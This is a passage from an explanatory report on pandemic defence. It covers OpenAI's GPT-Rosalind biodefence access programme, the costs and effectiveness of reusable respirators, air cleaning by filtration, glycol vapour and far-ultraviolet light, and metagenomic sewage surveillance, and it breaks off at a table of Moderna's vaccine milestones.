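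The programme began with GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery that OpenAI announced on 16 April 2026 in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*. At first only approved business customers in the United States could use it. They had to show that their research had a clear public benefit, that they had controls against misuse, and that only approved staff would have access. On 11 September OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide.

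In May, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced a programme specifically for defence. The company pays for selected developers of defensive tools to use GPT-Rosalind and has extended access to some US and allied government bodies. The June plan set out five areas of work: access for defenders, medical countermeasures, early warning, diagnostics and response, and measuring the results.

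| Area | Delivered by late 2026 | Promised or intended |
|---|---|---|
| Access for researchers | GPT-Rosalind, first in the US and then worldwide | Access to later Rosalind models |
| Access for governments | A route for approved US and allied bodies | Wider access over time |
| Screening of DNA orders | Access for Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds screening tools | Better detection of dangerous orders |
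| Medical countermeasures | Work with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory; access for CEPI, a coalition that funds epidemic vaccines | Faster development of vaccines and drugs |
| Early warning, masks and clean air | No finished tool announced | Support for expert teams |
| Measuring the results | Some earlier evaluations with outside groups | Studies of whether the tools improve defence |

OpenAI has delivered access, but it has not yet shown that the access produced a working defence. At the launch, its partners described their work cautiously. Fourth Eon said it was excited to test the model, Livermore said it was examining how AI could help, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory said it "intends" to build the model into a system for designing proteins. Some of these projects may have advanced since. The action plan is mostly in the future tense and gives no budgets or deadlines,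 so it will be hard to tell later whether OpenAI kept its promises.

The size of the head start is also uncertain. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4, one of its general models, on six of 11 kinds of research task, so its advantage was uneven. If the lags for other abilities held for biology, open models would match the April version between August and November 2026. Organisations outside the United States generally got access only in September, after that period had begun. OpenAI can renew the head start by giving partners each new version, but anyone who already has the older ability will keep it.

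The company's action plan acknowledges that progress in biology also depends on laboratories, materials and manufacturing, and asks governments to pay for testing facilities and extra production capacity. Early access to a model helps most with tasks that are largely analysis, such as improving the software that screens DNA orders. A few months' lead covers very little of the testing and manufacturing that a new vaccine needs.

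## Estimating when masks and clean air could be in place

Masks and clean air need very little new science, so when they could be ready depends mostly on money, factories and whether people will use them. They come first in the plan Snyder-Beattie described in his interview with 80,000 Hours, which has four parts: protective equipment, protected buildings, detection of new diseases, and medical countermeasures. Masks keep essential workers healthy enough to work, and protected buildings give people somewhere safe to take the masks off. Detection lets a country know when to start using both, and medicine eventually ends the emergency.

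Masks and protected buildings have to keep people safe until medicine is ready. They must also be simple, because a large part of the population will need them almost at once. For a disease that spreads only from person to person, Snyder-Beattie thinks masks are basically the only equipment people need for a while, since everyone who isn't essential can stay at home. Protected buildings matter most in the saturating scenario, in which the pathogen persists in the environment.

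### Disposable and reusable respirators

A respirator is a mask that seals against the face, so air comes in through the filter rather than around the edges. The N95 is the familiar disposable kind. An elastomeric respirator has a soft, reusable rubber or silicone facepiece and replaceable filters.

Snyder-Beattie gives elastomeric respirators a protection factor of about 100. Estimates for the N95 run from about 10 to 100, depending largely on fit. *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection* (Walker, Straus and colleagues, 2024) summarises a meeting of health workers, officials and manufacturers. One presenter attributed the elastomeric respirator's advantage to smaller leaks, since the two types' filters perform about equally well.

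The two kinds differ even more in how long they last. The figures below combine Snyder-Beattie's with those in a Federation of American Scientists policy proposal, *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*.

| | Disposable N95 | Reusable elastomeric respirator |
|---|---|---|
| Protection factor | About 10–100 | About 100 |
| Price | About $1 | $20–50 now; $10 is the target |
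| Time in use | About one day | Six months before the filters need changing |
| Shelf life | About 5 years | 20 years, or 10 for the facepiece and 5 for the filters |
| Masks for six months of daily use | About 180 | 1 |
| Storage space for an equivalent supply | 100% | About 1.5% |

Snyder-Beattie is reasonably confident that the price can fall to $10. Manufacturers could use food-grade silicone instead of medical-grade, fit one filter instead of the current two, and save through mass production. A $10 mask that keeps for 20 years costs 50 cents a year. Buying one for each of the roughly 340 million Americans would cost $3.4 billion, or $170 million a year over 20 years. The annual figure is about a sixtieth of the missile defence budget he compares it with.

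Both numbers in that calculation are optimistic. Wiblin, the interviewer, had paid about $50 for his mask, and the Federation gives a shelf life of ten years, half the length assumed. A $30 mask that lasts ten years costs $3 a year, six times the earlier estimate, and its filters would need replacing after five years. Even so, $3 a year is a small expense for an employer. The Federation compares the masks to fire alarms, which also cost $20 to $30 and need replacing every ten years.

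The saving is smaller once a pandemic starts and people wear the masks every day. Walker and colleagues cite estimates of $62.50 to $392.50 per person per year for N95s, about twice the $30 to $180 for reusable elastomeric respirators. Wiblin suggested that reusable masks were ten or a hundred times cheaper. The elastomeric estimate is well above the price of a mask, so it presumably includes costs such as spare parts and cleaning. The case for reusable masks rests more on supply. A country that stores one per worker does not have to find another 179 masks for each worker while every other country is trying to buy them too.

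Reusable masks muffle speech, collect condensation and look alarming, and Snyder-Beattie says health workers dislike wearing them for these reasons. But Walker and colleagues report that the 1,152 health workers in a 2016 survey preferred them to N95s in high-risk situations, and that about half of those in a larger 2021 survey preferred a reusable type. Unfamiliarity is another problem. AIHA's *Report Examines Potential for Use of Elastomeric Respirators in Healthcare* describes a National Academies study that could identify only two American health institutions relying mainly or entirely on elastomeric respirators.

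They also don't fit everyone. Snyder-Beattie says the model he showed fits about 90% of faces at the first attempt, and beards break the seal. Others can use powered respirators, in which a fan blows filtered air into a hood or facepiece, but these cost far more and can be loud. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific, whose work Walker and colleagues summarise, recommended that government stockpiles hold nine elastomeric respirators for every powered one.

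### How far masks could slow an epidemic

Suppose everyone wears a mask with a protection factor of 100 during a share c of their contacts with other people. The reproduction number R then becomes

R × (1 − 0.99c)².

A mask blocks 99% of particles, so over all their contacts an infected person releases 1 − 0.99c of what they would release without one. The people they meet breathe in the same fraction of whatever reaches them, so their exposure is (1 − 0.99c)² of what it would be without masks. When both people in a contact wear masks, exposure falls 10,000-fold, and Snyder-Beattie believes basically nothing gets through that, including measles.

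An outbreak that starts with a reproduction number of 10 begins to shrink only when c exceeds about 69%. Mask quality has little effect on this threshold, which would be 76% with a protection factor of 10, because most of the remaining spread happens while people have their masks off. It matters much more to a worker who spends a whole shift near infected people.

The formula assumes that whether one person wears a mask tells us nothing about whether the other does. Real contacts are not like that. Colleagues all wear masks at work and all take them off for lunch, and families go without them at home. If both people are masked in a share c of contacts and neither is in the rest, the reproduction number becomes R × (1 − 0.9999c), and the thresholds rise sharply:

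| Reproduction number without masks | Threshold if masking is independent | Threshold if people mask and unmask together |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 (the original COVID-19 virus) | 41% | 64% |
| 5.5 (Gopal and colleagues' Wildfire threshold) | 58% | 82% |
| 10 | 69% | 90% |

The right-hand column is more realistic but also the hardest to reach, because c should weight each contact by how much infection it would cause. An evening with an infected relative counts for much more than a minute in a shop.

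An outbreak that masks confine to homes will burn out, because each household has only so many people to infect. But a household also multiplies any infection that gets in. Suppose that one person infects the other three people at home, and that each of the four would infect six outsiders if nobody wore masks. The household would then cause 24 infections outside the home, and masks would have to prevent about 96% of them to stop the outbreak growing. At most about 4% of contacts outside the home could be unmasked, and a daily lunch in a crowded canteen could easily exceed that. Masks would have to prevent a smaller share if infected people noticed their symptoms and stayed at home.

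The formula also assumes that masks filter air in both directions. Many older elastomeric respirators have a valve that lets exhaled air out unfiltered, so they protect the wearer but not other people. If everyone wore that kind, the independent threshold for a reproduction number of 10 would rise from 69% to 91%. The Federation of American Scientists names two newer models that filter both ways. One of them, which Snyder-Beattie demonstrated, was developed with a grant from BARDA, the US agency that funds medical products for emergencies.

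Finally, the formula treats the risk of infection as proportional to the number of particles a person inhales, and ignores other routes. Someone who would have inhaled a thousand infectious doses would still inhale ten through a mask that stops 99% of them, and could still catch the disease. People could also be infected by touching their eyes, but goggles or a plastic visor are much easier to improvise than a respirator.

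### The failure of 2020

The main case of failure is COVID-19. The United States already had a national stockpile, which had distributed more than 85.1 million disposable respirators during the 2009 influenza pandemic, according to the National Academies. Even then, *NIOSH looks to expand use of elastomeric respirators* reports, the masks that arrived were not always the models that hospital staff had trained with and tested for fit.

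Supplies fell far short in 2020. Sinha (2021) cites a study that attributed the shortfall to small hospital reserves, a surge in demand, a poorly maintained national stockpile and dependence on foreign factories. These problems made each other worse, because hospitals with little in reserve all ordered at once, the stockpile could not cover the difference, and buyers everywhere competed for the same factories' output. Sinha wrote that shortages persisted a year into the pandemic.

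Health workers had to reuse masks designed for a single use. CU Anschutz's *Open Philanthropy Project Funds Urgent PPE Research at ColoradoSPH* describes hospitals collecting respirators at the end of each day, and a $250,000 gift that funded research on the problem. Emergency doctors founded Get Us PPE in March 2020 to distribute donated equipment, and its volunteers received thousands of requests from all 50 states. CDC's *Supplementing the Supply of N95s with Reusable Elastomeric Half Mask Respirators* reports that some organisations turned to elastomeric respirators because they could not get N95s.

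Expired masks with broken elastic bands drew attention at the time, and Snyder-Beattie first blamed them for the shortage before correcting himself. Better stock rotation would not have solved a shortage that large.

A larger stock of disposable masks would not solve the problem either. The Federation of American Scientists counted about 540 million N95s in the national stockpile in 2022 and about 50 million essential workers. At one mask per worker per day, the stock would last less than 11 days. Supplying those workers for six months would take about 9 billion masks.

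American factories could not make up the difference. AMMA's *New York Hands Out Chinese Masks During Wildfire Smoke Emergency* (2026), a press release from a trade association of medical manufacturers, puts its members' output at about 435 million N95s a year and their surge capacity at 1.5 billion. The association wants governments to buy from its members, so it has a reason to overstate their capacity. Even if the figure is right, 1.5 billion a year would give each essential worker one new mask every 12 days. Factories also need workers, and the Federation notes that US government planners expect up to 40% of staff to be absent in an extreme pandemic.

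### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

The obvious remedy is to add reusable masks to the national stockpile. Walker and colleagues recommended first buying 200,000, for about $10 million, to cover the hospital staff most at risk. Gryphon Scientific had calculated that protecting the essential workforce for 150 days would take 58 million masks, so the proposed purchase would be about 0.3% of that number.

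The stockpile has no specific mandate to hold protective equipment. Walker and colleagues explain that it has historically bought products with no commercial market, such as certain vaccines, and that it paid for masks with emergency money that has since run out. In April 2025, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security described the great majority of the stockpile's respirators as foreign-made and disposable, and asked Congress to fund reusable ones (*Reusable Respirators to Protect Workers at Risk During Emergencies*). The philanthropic fund Founders Pledge had recommended a $539,800 grant for the centre to press for this change.

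Federal policy has since moved responsibility for masks towards the states. According to ASPR's *Jurisdictional Stockpile Program*, the agency, which runs the national stockpile, began helping states, cities and tribes build their own in response to a March 2025 executive order. ASPR's *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026) calls these local stocks the "first-line source" of anything that can be bought commercially, including masks. The national stockpile will concentrate on specialised products. ASPR offers the states advice, exercises and selected supplies, but acknowledges there is no dedicated federal funding for their stockpiles.

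This arrangement puts masks closer to the people who need them, and North Dakota already has a large local store. But a state pays the full cost of its stockpile, while neighbouring states share the benefit of a slower epidemic. The Federation of American Scientists noted that many states were already discarding the masks they had bought in 2020. It proposed that the federal government require every organisation receiving federal preparedness money to keep one reusable respirator for each critical worker, which would at least tie the requirement to a source of funding.

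Protective equipment bought in bulk can expire before it is used, as happened in Canada. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada examined the country's emergency stockpile in *Public Health Emergency Stockpile* (2026). *Public Health Agency wrote off $331 million in supplies* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet Rebel News that quotes the audit, reports that the agency in charge held 162.5 million N95s against a target of 6 million. In one year, the agency wrote off $331 million of supplies and distributed $27 million. About 84 million items had already expired, nearly all of them protective equipment, and auditors expected about three-quarters of the protective equipment to expire by the end of March 2027.

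Canada had bought far more masks than the agency's target called for, but too few for a catastrophic epidemic. If essential workers make up the same share of the population as in the United States, Canada has about 6 million of them. A stockpile of the target size would last these workers one day, and the actual stock would last about four weeks. The waste came from buying short-lived masks all at once, which suggests that Canada needed longer-lasting masks more than it needed fewer masks. But a write-off on this scale will make it harder for any health minister to ask for a larger stockpile.

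Respirator approval has become faster in the US. NIOSH, the agency that certifies respirators, cut its average processing time from 100 days in 2024 to 65 days from mid-May 2025 and issued 528 new approvals in 2025, according to AMMA (2026), which cites the agency's own report. The government had reversed staff cuts that threatened this work. NIOSH also investigated 4,163 suspicious online listings for respirators and judged 1,245 of them fraudulent. Such listings are a risk for any plan that relies on households buying their own masks in an emergency.

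Mask distribution had a partial test in July 2026, when smoke from Canadian wildfires reached more than 20 states. AMMA's *As Canadian Wildfire Smoke Chokes 20+ States* reports that New York City gave out free masks at hundreds of libraries, police precincts and fire stations, and that Wayne County, Michigan, gave older residents 70,000 from its stockpile. AMMA complained that many of the masks were KN95s, which are made to a Chinese standard. The episode shows that cities can hand out masks within days, but people had to collect many of them in person, and in an epidemic a queue at a library would spread the disease. Snyder-Beattie wants essential workers to wake up and find a respirator on the doorstep, which would require the address lists that Gopal and colleagues recommend.

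### When masks could be ready

Approval takes about two months, and manufacturers already sell suitable masks, so when essential workers could have them depends on who pays and how quickly factories can produce them. Gryphon Scientific's estimate of 58 million masks would cost $580 million at the target price of $10 each, or $2.9 billion at $50 each. Snyder-Beattie puts the number of people who would have to leave home at 30 million, and masks for them would cost $300 million at the target price. He thinks a group of philanthropists could pay for that without waiting for a government. ProEquip, a non-profit that his organisation funds, is working towards such a stockpile.

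If a buyer committed the money in early 2027 and wanted 58 million masks for American essential workers within two years, factories would have to make about 80,000 a day. This seems achievable for a one-piece silicone mask that needs little assembly, though nobody has demonstrated production at that scale. Early 2029 is therefore a reasonable date for protecting these workers, if the money arrives. At the same rate, making masks for all 340 million Americans would take more than 11 years, so covering the public by the early 2030s would need several times the output.

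Walker and colleagues recommend buying more slowly, with purchases spread over the product's shelf life. This keeps manufacturers in business and prevents the whole stock from expiring at once, as much of Canada's is about to. But with a ten-year shelf life, a programme that began in 2027 would finish in about 2037. A government could avoid most of this delay by buying the full stock quickly and then replacing a tenth of it every year.

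Legal requirements could cause further delay in an emergency. The Federation of American Scientists points out that US employers who give staff an elastomeric respirator normally have to run a full protection programme, including medical evaluations. Regulators relaxed these rules in past pandemics, and they could announce in advance when they would do so again.

These dates are for when masks could be in storage, which doesn't guarantee that people will wear them. Essential workers facing a lethal disease would have a strong motive to do so, and Snyder-Beattie expects most people to do their best in those circumstances. Containment is harder because the public would have to wear masks in up to 90% of contacts that matter, possibly for months. People take masks off to eat, so containment also needs cleaner air.

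### How buildings can clean the air

In a room with well-mixed air, the concentration of infectious particles settles at

E ÷ (λV),

where E is the number of particles an infected person gives off per hour, V is the volume of the room, and λ is the rate at which all processes together remove or destroy particles, in room volumes per hour. Opening a window, running a filter and killing microbes in the air all raise λ, so engineers can add their effects together.

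If a room starts with a λ of 2 per hour, a portable filter that cleans the room's air six times an hour raises λ to 8 and cuts the concentration to a quarter. A 30-fold cut would need a λ of 60, equivalent to replacing all the air once a minute, which is difficult to do with fans in an ordinary room.

A fourfold cut is still very useful alongside masks. If people mask and unmask together and the reproduction number starts at 10, they need masks in 90% of contacts to bring it down to 1. If filters cut the risk of every unmasked contact to a quarter, 60% is enough. This calculation is optimistic because room filters do little about the air passing directly between two people talking across a table.

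**Ventilation** replaces indoor air with outdoor air. It is simple and many buildings already have the equipment, but heating or cooling the incoming air costs money. It is the wrong approach if the pathogen is in the outdoor air.

**Filtration** passes air through a mat of fibres that traps particles. Engineers first developed HEPA filters, the most familiar high-grade type, to protect Manhattan Project workers from radioactive dust. A fan that pushes filtered air into a building also raises the pressure inside, so air leaks out through the cracks instead of in. Laboratories combine this technique with careful handling to keep mice with no immune system alive. This is good evidence that filtered enclosures can work even against organisms in the surroundings, but trained staff run those facilities.

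Snyder-Beattie thinks much of the equipment for doing this in homes already exists. He estimates that about 60% of American houses have a furnace fan strong enough to push air through a HEPA filter, and he suggests people might be able to improvise filters from fibreglass insulation. He says this works "on paper". When he gave the interview, he said nobody in the world was working on it full time, and he wanted a team to test the methods and find out where they fail.

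**Glycol vapours** appear to kill airborne microbes by damaging their outer membranes and drying them out. Theatres and the gas industry already use two of these chemicals, propylene glycol and triethylene glycol. People tolerate the vapour much better than microbes do because human lungs contain plenty of water, and it works at concentrations too low to see. Snyder-Beattie says the United States already makes enough triethylene glycol to treat all its industrial floor space continuously, along with some homes, and that people could spread it with humidifiers or even a damp towel.

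The most impressive evidence comes from studies in military barracks in the 1940s, in which, by his account, the vapour reduced airborne pathogens about 10,000-fold. He cautions that this is close to a best case. In an ordinary building, he expects a reduction of about 30-fold, because air moving in and out carries the vapour away. That would still be better than most filters could achieve, but it is his own estimate. Neither figure measures how many fewer people would fall ill.

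He calls the vapours extremely safe but wants more studies of people who breathe them for long periods. We can't infer much from occasional exposure at a theatre about the effects on a child who sleeps in treated air every night for a year. A government might reasonably accept that uncertainty in an epidemic that killed a large share of those it infected, but it would not in an ordinary winter.

**Far-ultraviolet light** has a shorter wavelength than the light from conventional germicidal lamps. Both kinds damage the genetic material and proteins of microbes. Conventional lamps can also hurt skin and eyes, so installers usually point them at the ceiling or use them in empty rooms. The outer layers of the skin and eye absorb most far-ultraviolet light before it reaches living cells underneath, so far-ultraviolet lamps could be used to treat the air in occupied rooms. The main safety questions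 are the effects of years of daily exposure and of ozone, an irritant gas that the lamps produce in small amounts.

Far-ultraviolet light may be the best permanent solution because it is silent and works without anyone's cooperation. In the interview, Wiblin described ultraviolet lamps as expensive and scarce. Snyder-Beattie agreed that they belonged in a longer-term plan and did not think anyone could install them everywhere within two years.

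### When buildings could be ready

Mask buyers can look for a NIOSH approval. Buyers of glycol vapour or far-ultraviolet lamps need something similar: a dose shown to prevent infection in occupied rooms, a limit that is safe for people exposed all year, and a cheap way to check that the level in a room is between the two. Producing this evidence takes trials that count illnesses over at least one winter, and probably several.

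Emergency methods could arrive sooner than permanent ones. Snyder-Beattie wants a team to spend two years testing vapours and improvised filters, then publish a guidebook for households. (His target for the whole plan is two and a half years.) A team that started in early 2027 would publish the guidebook in 2029. Most of the materials are already in people's homes or in industrial supply chains, so installation could wait until an emergency, when millions of frightened people would have the time and motivation to do it. But they might seal their homes badly and believe they were safe.

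Permanent installation is slower because owners have to pay for it before anything has happened. Hospitals and schools could buy portable filters now, but most landlords have little reason to. The following dates are rough estimates for the United States and assume that serious funding begins in 2027:

| Defence | Main obstacle in late 2026 | Earliest plausible date |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable masks for essential workers | Nobody has committed the money | 2029 |
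| Reusable masks for the whole public | Factory output and willingness to wear them | Early 2030s |
| Tested emergency guide to protecting homes | Almost no testing | 2029 |
| Better filters in most shared rooms | Cost to building owners | Early to mid-2030s |
| Far-ultraviolet light in most shared rooms | Long-term safety data, price and supply | Mid-2030s or later |

The dates for masks are the most certain, because masks already exist and the only shortfall is in quantity. The dates for buildings could slip by years if trials showed that cleaner air prevented fewer infections than expected from laboratory measurements. A severe but manageable epidemic in the meantime could bring all these dates forward.

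Other countries could move faster. Snyder-Beattie estimates that one philanthropist could cover everyone in Norway for about $50 million. Wiblin guessed that the world has a billion essential workers, whose masks would cost $10 billion at the target price and $50 billion at the price he paid for his own. Lowering the price may therefore do more than any US government decision to get masks to poorer countries sooner.

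## Estimating how fast an outbreak could be found and treated

Masks and filters give people time to develop medicines, but nobody can start work on a vaccine until someone notices the new disease. An estimate of how long the emergency would last therefore depends on how far the disease spreads before anyone detects it and how long governments and drug companies then take to protect most people.

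### How sequencing reveals an unknown organism

Most laboratory tests look for one pathogen at a time. A PCR test uses short genetic probes that stick only to the genome of a chosen organism, so it can miss a disease nobody was expecting. Metagenomic sequencing can detect organisms without a target chosen in advance. A laboratory breaks all the genetic material in sewage, air samples or nasal swabs into short fragments and reads millions or billions of them. Software then compares each fragment with databases of known organisms.

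Many fragments match nothing, usually because they come from harmless microbes that nobody has catalogued. Analysts can search these fragments for resemblance to known threats. In an example from Grimm's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, AI software predicts that a fragment matching no known pathogen encodes a protein that would look very like the one influenza viruses use to infect cells, and an AI agent sends the fragment to a person for urgent review.

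Analysts can also look for growth, which doesn't require knowing what the organism is. A fragment from a spreading disease becomes more common week after week. If a laboratory expects to read a certain fragment 10 times a week, chance alone would push the count to 20 or more about once in 300 weeks. A laboratory tracking a million such fragments would therefore see thousands of these jumps every week even with no outbreak. If the count goes from 10 to 20 to 40 to 80, chance is no longer a plausible explanation, but by then the weekly number of infections has also grown eightfold. Seeing the same rise in several cities gives certainty sooner, which is one reason to monitor many places.

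### How many people would catch it first

Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, estimated how much sequencing early detection would take. They combined sewage data from four studies with estimates of how many local people had each virus, and assumed that a laboratory detects a virus once it has read 100 of its fragments. The number of fragments it must read each week is then roughly

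(100 ÷ r) × (1% ÷ c).

Here r is the share of all fragments that come from the virus in a week when 1% of the population catches it, and c is the share of people who have caught it by the time of detection. The formula does not depend on the outbreak's speed, because fast and slow outbreaks leave about the same total amount of virus in the sewage by the time they have infected the same number of people. If r is one in ten million, detecting the virus by the time 1% of people have caught it takes a billion fragments a week, and detecting it by 0.01% takes 100 billion.

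r is very uncertain. For the COVID-19 virus it varied about 600-fold between studies, and Grimm and colleagues suspect that differences in sewers and laboratory methods are the cause. Norovirus, which causes stomach infections, is much easier to find in sewage. Influenza A appeared only after two of the research teams enriched their samples, using probes that pull out fragments of about 40 known respiratory viruses. Enrichment makes detection far cheaper, but only for the viruses the probes target, and it may make unexpected ones harder to find.

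Two other estimates cover whole systems. In 2024, the Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Detecting Genetically Engineered Viruses* gave a best guess for an engineered virus that people shed as they do the COVID-19 virus. Grimm, who worked at the same organisation, later used his own simulations to estimate the cost of a US national system.

| Estimate | Sample | Share infected at detection | Cost a year |
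|---|---|---|---|
| Grimm and colleagues, virus like COVID-19 | Sewage, one site | 1% | $144,000 to $11.8 million |
| Grimm and colleagues, virus like COVID-19 | Sewage, one site | 0.01% | $2 million to over $1 billion |
| Grimm and colleagues, virus like norovirus | Sewage, one site | 0.01% | $141,000 to $5.9 million |
| Grimm and colleagues, COVID-19 virus with enrichment | Sewage, one site | 0.01% | $69,000 to $287,000 |
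| Nucleic Acid Observatory, engineered virus | Sewage, monitored areas | 0.2% | About $1.5 million |
| Grimm | Nasal swabs at 20 US airports | 0.015% of air travellers | $44 million |
| Grimm | Aircraft sewage at six US airports | 0.04% of travellers | $10 million |

The ranges are so wide that any single figure for the cost of early detection would be misleading. RAND's *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* gives this lack of evidence on cost and performance as one reason investment has been limited. Grimm's figures are the most useful for a government planning a national system, but they come from someone whose organisation does this work, and no airport has tested them.

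The shares also cover only the people a system monitors. Suppose a disease starts in a country that supplies one in 50 of the travellers, and almost nobody elsewhere has it. When 0.015% of all travellers have caught it, about 0.75% of that country's travellers have. If those travellers are typical of the population, a country of 50 million already has about 375,000 infections.

### What a few days are worth

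An outbreak that doubles every d days grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t days. If it doubles every three days, finding it 30 days earlier means finding it after ten fewer doublings, when it is about 1,000 times smaller.

Whether earlier detection saves lives depends on the response. If the response pushes the reproduction number below 1, starting when the outbreak is 1,000 times smaller makes the total number of cases about 1,000 times smaller. A small outbreak is also easier to control, because health workers can trace the contacts of 1,000 people but not of a million. If the response only slows the spread, most of the same people eventually catch the disease, and the main benefit of the early warning is an extra month to prepare.

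The same arithmetic applies to the days a sample spends in transit and in the laboratory:

| Days from sample to result | Growth with a 3-day doubling time | Growth with a 30-day doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 25-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 7 | 5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 3 | 2-fold | 1.1-fold |

Suppose 0.2% of people have caught a fast-spreading disease when a laboratory collects the decisive sample. About 0.4% will have caught it after three days, and about 5% after 14 days. Cutting the wait from 14 days to three helps nearly as much as detecting the outbreak at 0.015% instead of 0.2%, and may cost much less. For a slow-spreading disease, the same 11 days make little difference.

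### Infections that cause no illness at first

Hospitals can give the earliest warning of a disease that quickly makes people seriously ill. *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics* models hospitals that test emergency patients for high-priority virus families, and its predictions depend on how many infected people go to hospital and how soon. For example, if one infected person in 30 needs hospital care ten days after infection, and infections double every three days, the first patient arrives when roughly 300 people have caught the disease. Sewage monitoring would rarely detect such an outbreak as early.

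This advantage shrinks when fewer infected people become ill. For polio, *Non-detection of emerging and re-emerging pathogens in wastewater surveillance* uses a figure of one case of paralysis per 2,000 infections among unvaccinated people. At that rate, there is about an 8% chance that 5,000 infections would cause no paralysis. In New York State in 2022, one young adult went to hospital with paralysis. By October 2024 doctors had seen no other case, although laboratories had repeatedly found the virus in several communities' sewage. A health service that relied on patients alone would have seen one isolated case and missed the outbreak.

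Hospital monitoring cannot catch a Stealth pandemic in time, because people fall ill so long after infection. Suppose that infections double every month and serious illness begins five years after infection. Starting from a single case, infections would reach all of humanity after about 33 doublings, or less than three years, so everyone could be infected before the first person fell ill. Kaufman (2025), in *Scaling the NAO's Stealth Pathogen Early-Warning System*, names this kind of threat as one of the Nucleic Acid Observatory's main concerns. HIV spreads far less easily than the pathogen in this example, but it had been spreading among people for decades before American doctors described AIDS in 1981.

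Detection by sequencing would make a large difference. If a sewage system found the slow disease when 0.2% of people had caught it, about nine doublings, or nine months, would remain. That is enough time to tell people how the infection spreads and to develop a test. For a Stealth pandemic, then, it is more important to sequence enough material in enough places than to get results a few days sooner.

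### What surveillance exists in late 2026

The largest American programmes still look mostly for known diseases. The CDC's traveller programme had enrolled more than a million people and analysed over 2,600 samples of aircraft sewage by February 2026, according to *US Air Travel Biosurveillance Program Surpasses 1 Million Participants* (2026). The programme reported a new strain of influenza seven days before anyone else published a sequence. But the CDC says that laboratories first run targeted tests on sewage for pathogens of concern, then sequence some of the samples that test positive. An organism that no targeted test detects would therefore not be sequenced. Grimm writes that the CDC's funding pays only for targeted tests, even though the national sewage monitoring system already collects samples from areas where more than 100 million people live.

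Air sampling is at an earlier stage. In *Environmental air monitoring in international airports*, samplers at four American airports detected the COVID-19 virus in 98.3% of samples, and sequencing found 30 species of virus. The sequencing used enrichment, so the result is more informative about known viruses than new ones.

Smaller groups do the untargeted sequencing. According to the Nucleic Acid Observatory, CASPER, a network of laboratories, processed samples from twenty American cities in October 2025. SecureBio (2026), which has since absorbed the Observatory, reported that by March 2026 CASPER had published 1.3 trillion fragments, more than half of the untargeted sewage sequencing data in the main public archive. SecureBio had also sequenced more than 16,000 nasal swabs in Boston. Aircraft sewage looks promising too. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance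 of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) found in a preliminary comparison that human viruses made up a much larger share of aircraft sewage than of city sewage. It argues that who is sampled can matter less than how much other microbes drown out the viruses.

The results so far are encouraging but mostly concern measles. CASPER once found it in sewage from an area of more than a million people, only one of whom had the disease. Lungfish (2026), a sequencing team that works with health departments, detected it in two states before doctors had reported any cases. SecureBio counts 21 further detections but notes that it would also need to know how many outbreaks the network missed. *Wastewater Surveillance as an Event Detection System*, a study of 281 American counties, found that sewage gave warning of COVID-19 four to six days before case counts did. If cases double every three days, an outbreak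 detected that much earlier would be between a quarter and two-fifths of the size it would reach by the time case counts gave warning.

Speed is the main weakness. CASPER usually takes about 14 days from collecting a sample to telling a health department, and its best time was seven. In August 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave SecureBio $17.2 million to cut the time to three days within a year. SecureBio's *Building a Three Day Early Warning* attributes most of the expected gain to better transport, automated laboratory steps and faster data processing. SecureBio acknowledges that it has yet to show that detection can be fast enough to protect people, and that a national system would need far more money.

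The federal plan, Biothreat Radar, is a CDC system that would detect new pathogens with a 24-hour turnaround. Grimm thinks a national system would take two to three years to build, at up to $100 million a year. Its funding is unsettled. *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a House committee bill from June that would pay for early-warning radars while cutting the CDC's total budget by $1 billion and a hospital preparedness programme by $237 million. The Senate committee released its own bills only on 16 November, according to KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026). The White House had again asked for much deeper cuts to the health department. Congress rejected such cuts last year, and Faust (2026), in *The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again*, thinks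 it will do so again.

If Congress provides the money and construction starts in 2027, the United States could have national untargeted surveillance by about 2029 or 2030. Europe has not set an earlier date. *Testing wastewater for public health*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes combining untargeted sequencing to discover new threats with targeted monitoring of known ones, but this framework is still several steps away from a running system.

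### When a warning leads to no action

In 2025, a contractor sequencing American sewage found fragments of the COVID-19 virus beside genetic material that looked synthetic, and could not rule out a malicious origin. Its report reached health officials just before a holiday weekend, was full of jargon, and did not explain how the samples were collected. Experts took several days to establish that the material was laboratory contamination (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology*, 2026).

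If the threat had been real and had doubled every three days, a four-day delay would have let it grow to about two and a half times its size. The next delay might be longer, because people learn to ignore alarms after false ones. If a national system raised one false alarm a month and a real attack happened once in ten years (both numbers are invented), an official who ignored every alarm would be right more than 99% of the time.

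BioWatch, a US government programme to detect biological attacks, has been criticised for two decades. State and local officials lost trust in it because of its false positives, and it lacked agreed procedures for acting on a detection. In 2024, sewage tests in several places in the United States picked up H5 influenza, which had been spreading among dairy cows. Health departments spent heavily on investigations before they traced the signals to milk processing plants and water from washing farm vehicles.

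The centre recommends deciding in advance which kinds of signal call for which response, who has the authority to order it, and what to tell the public if the signal turns out to be harmless. PulseNet, a network that sequences bacteria from food poisoning cases, is a good precedent. It introduced sequencing in stages, along with trained staff and common methods, and one estimate credits it with preventing 270,000 illnesses and saving $500 million a year. However, PulseNet deals with familiar diseases, and its results don't require anyone to decide whether to close a city. Someone making that decision from a few hundred fragments of an unknown virus would want more evidence, and the estimate of response time has to include the days spent waiting for it.

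### From a sequence to a vaccinated population

COVID-19 vaccines are the best measured case of a fast medical response. The dates for the American company Moderna show where the time went:

| Milestone | Date | Days since publication of the sequence |
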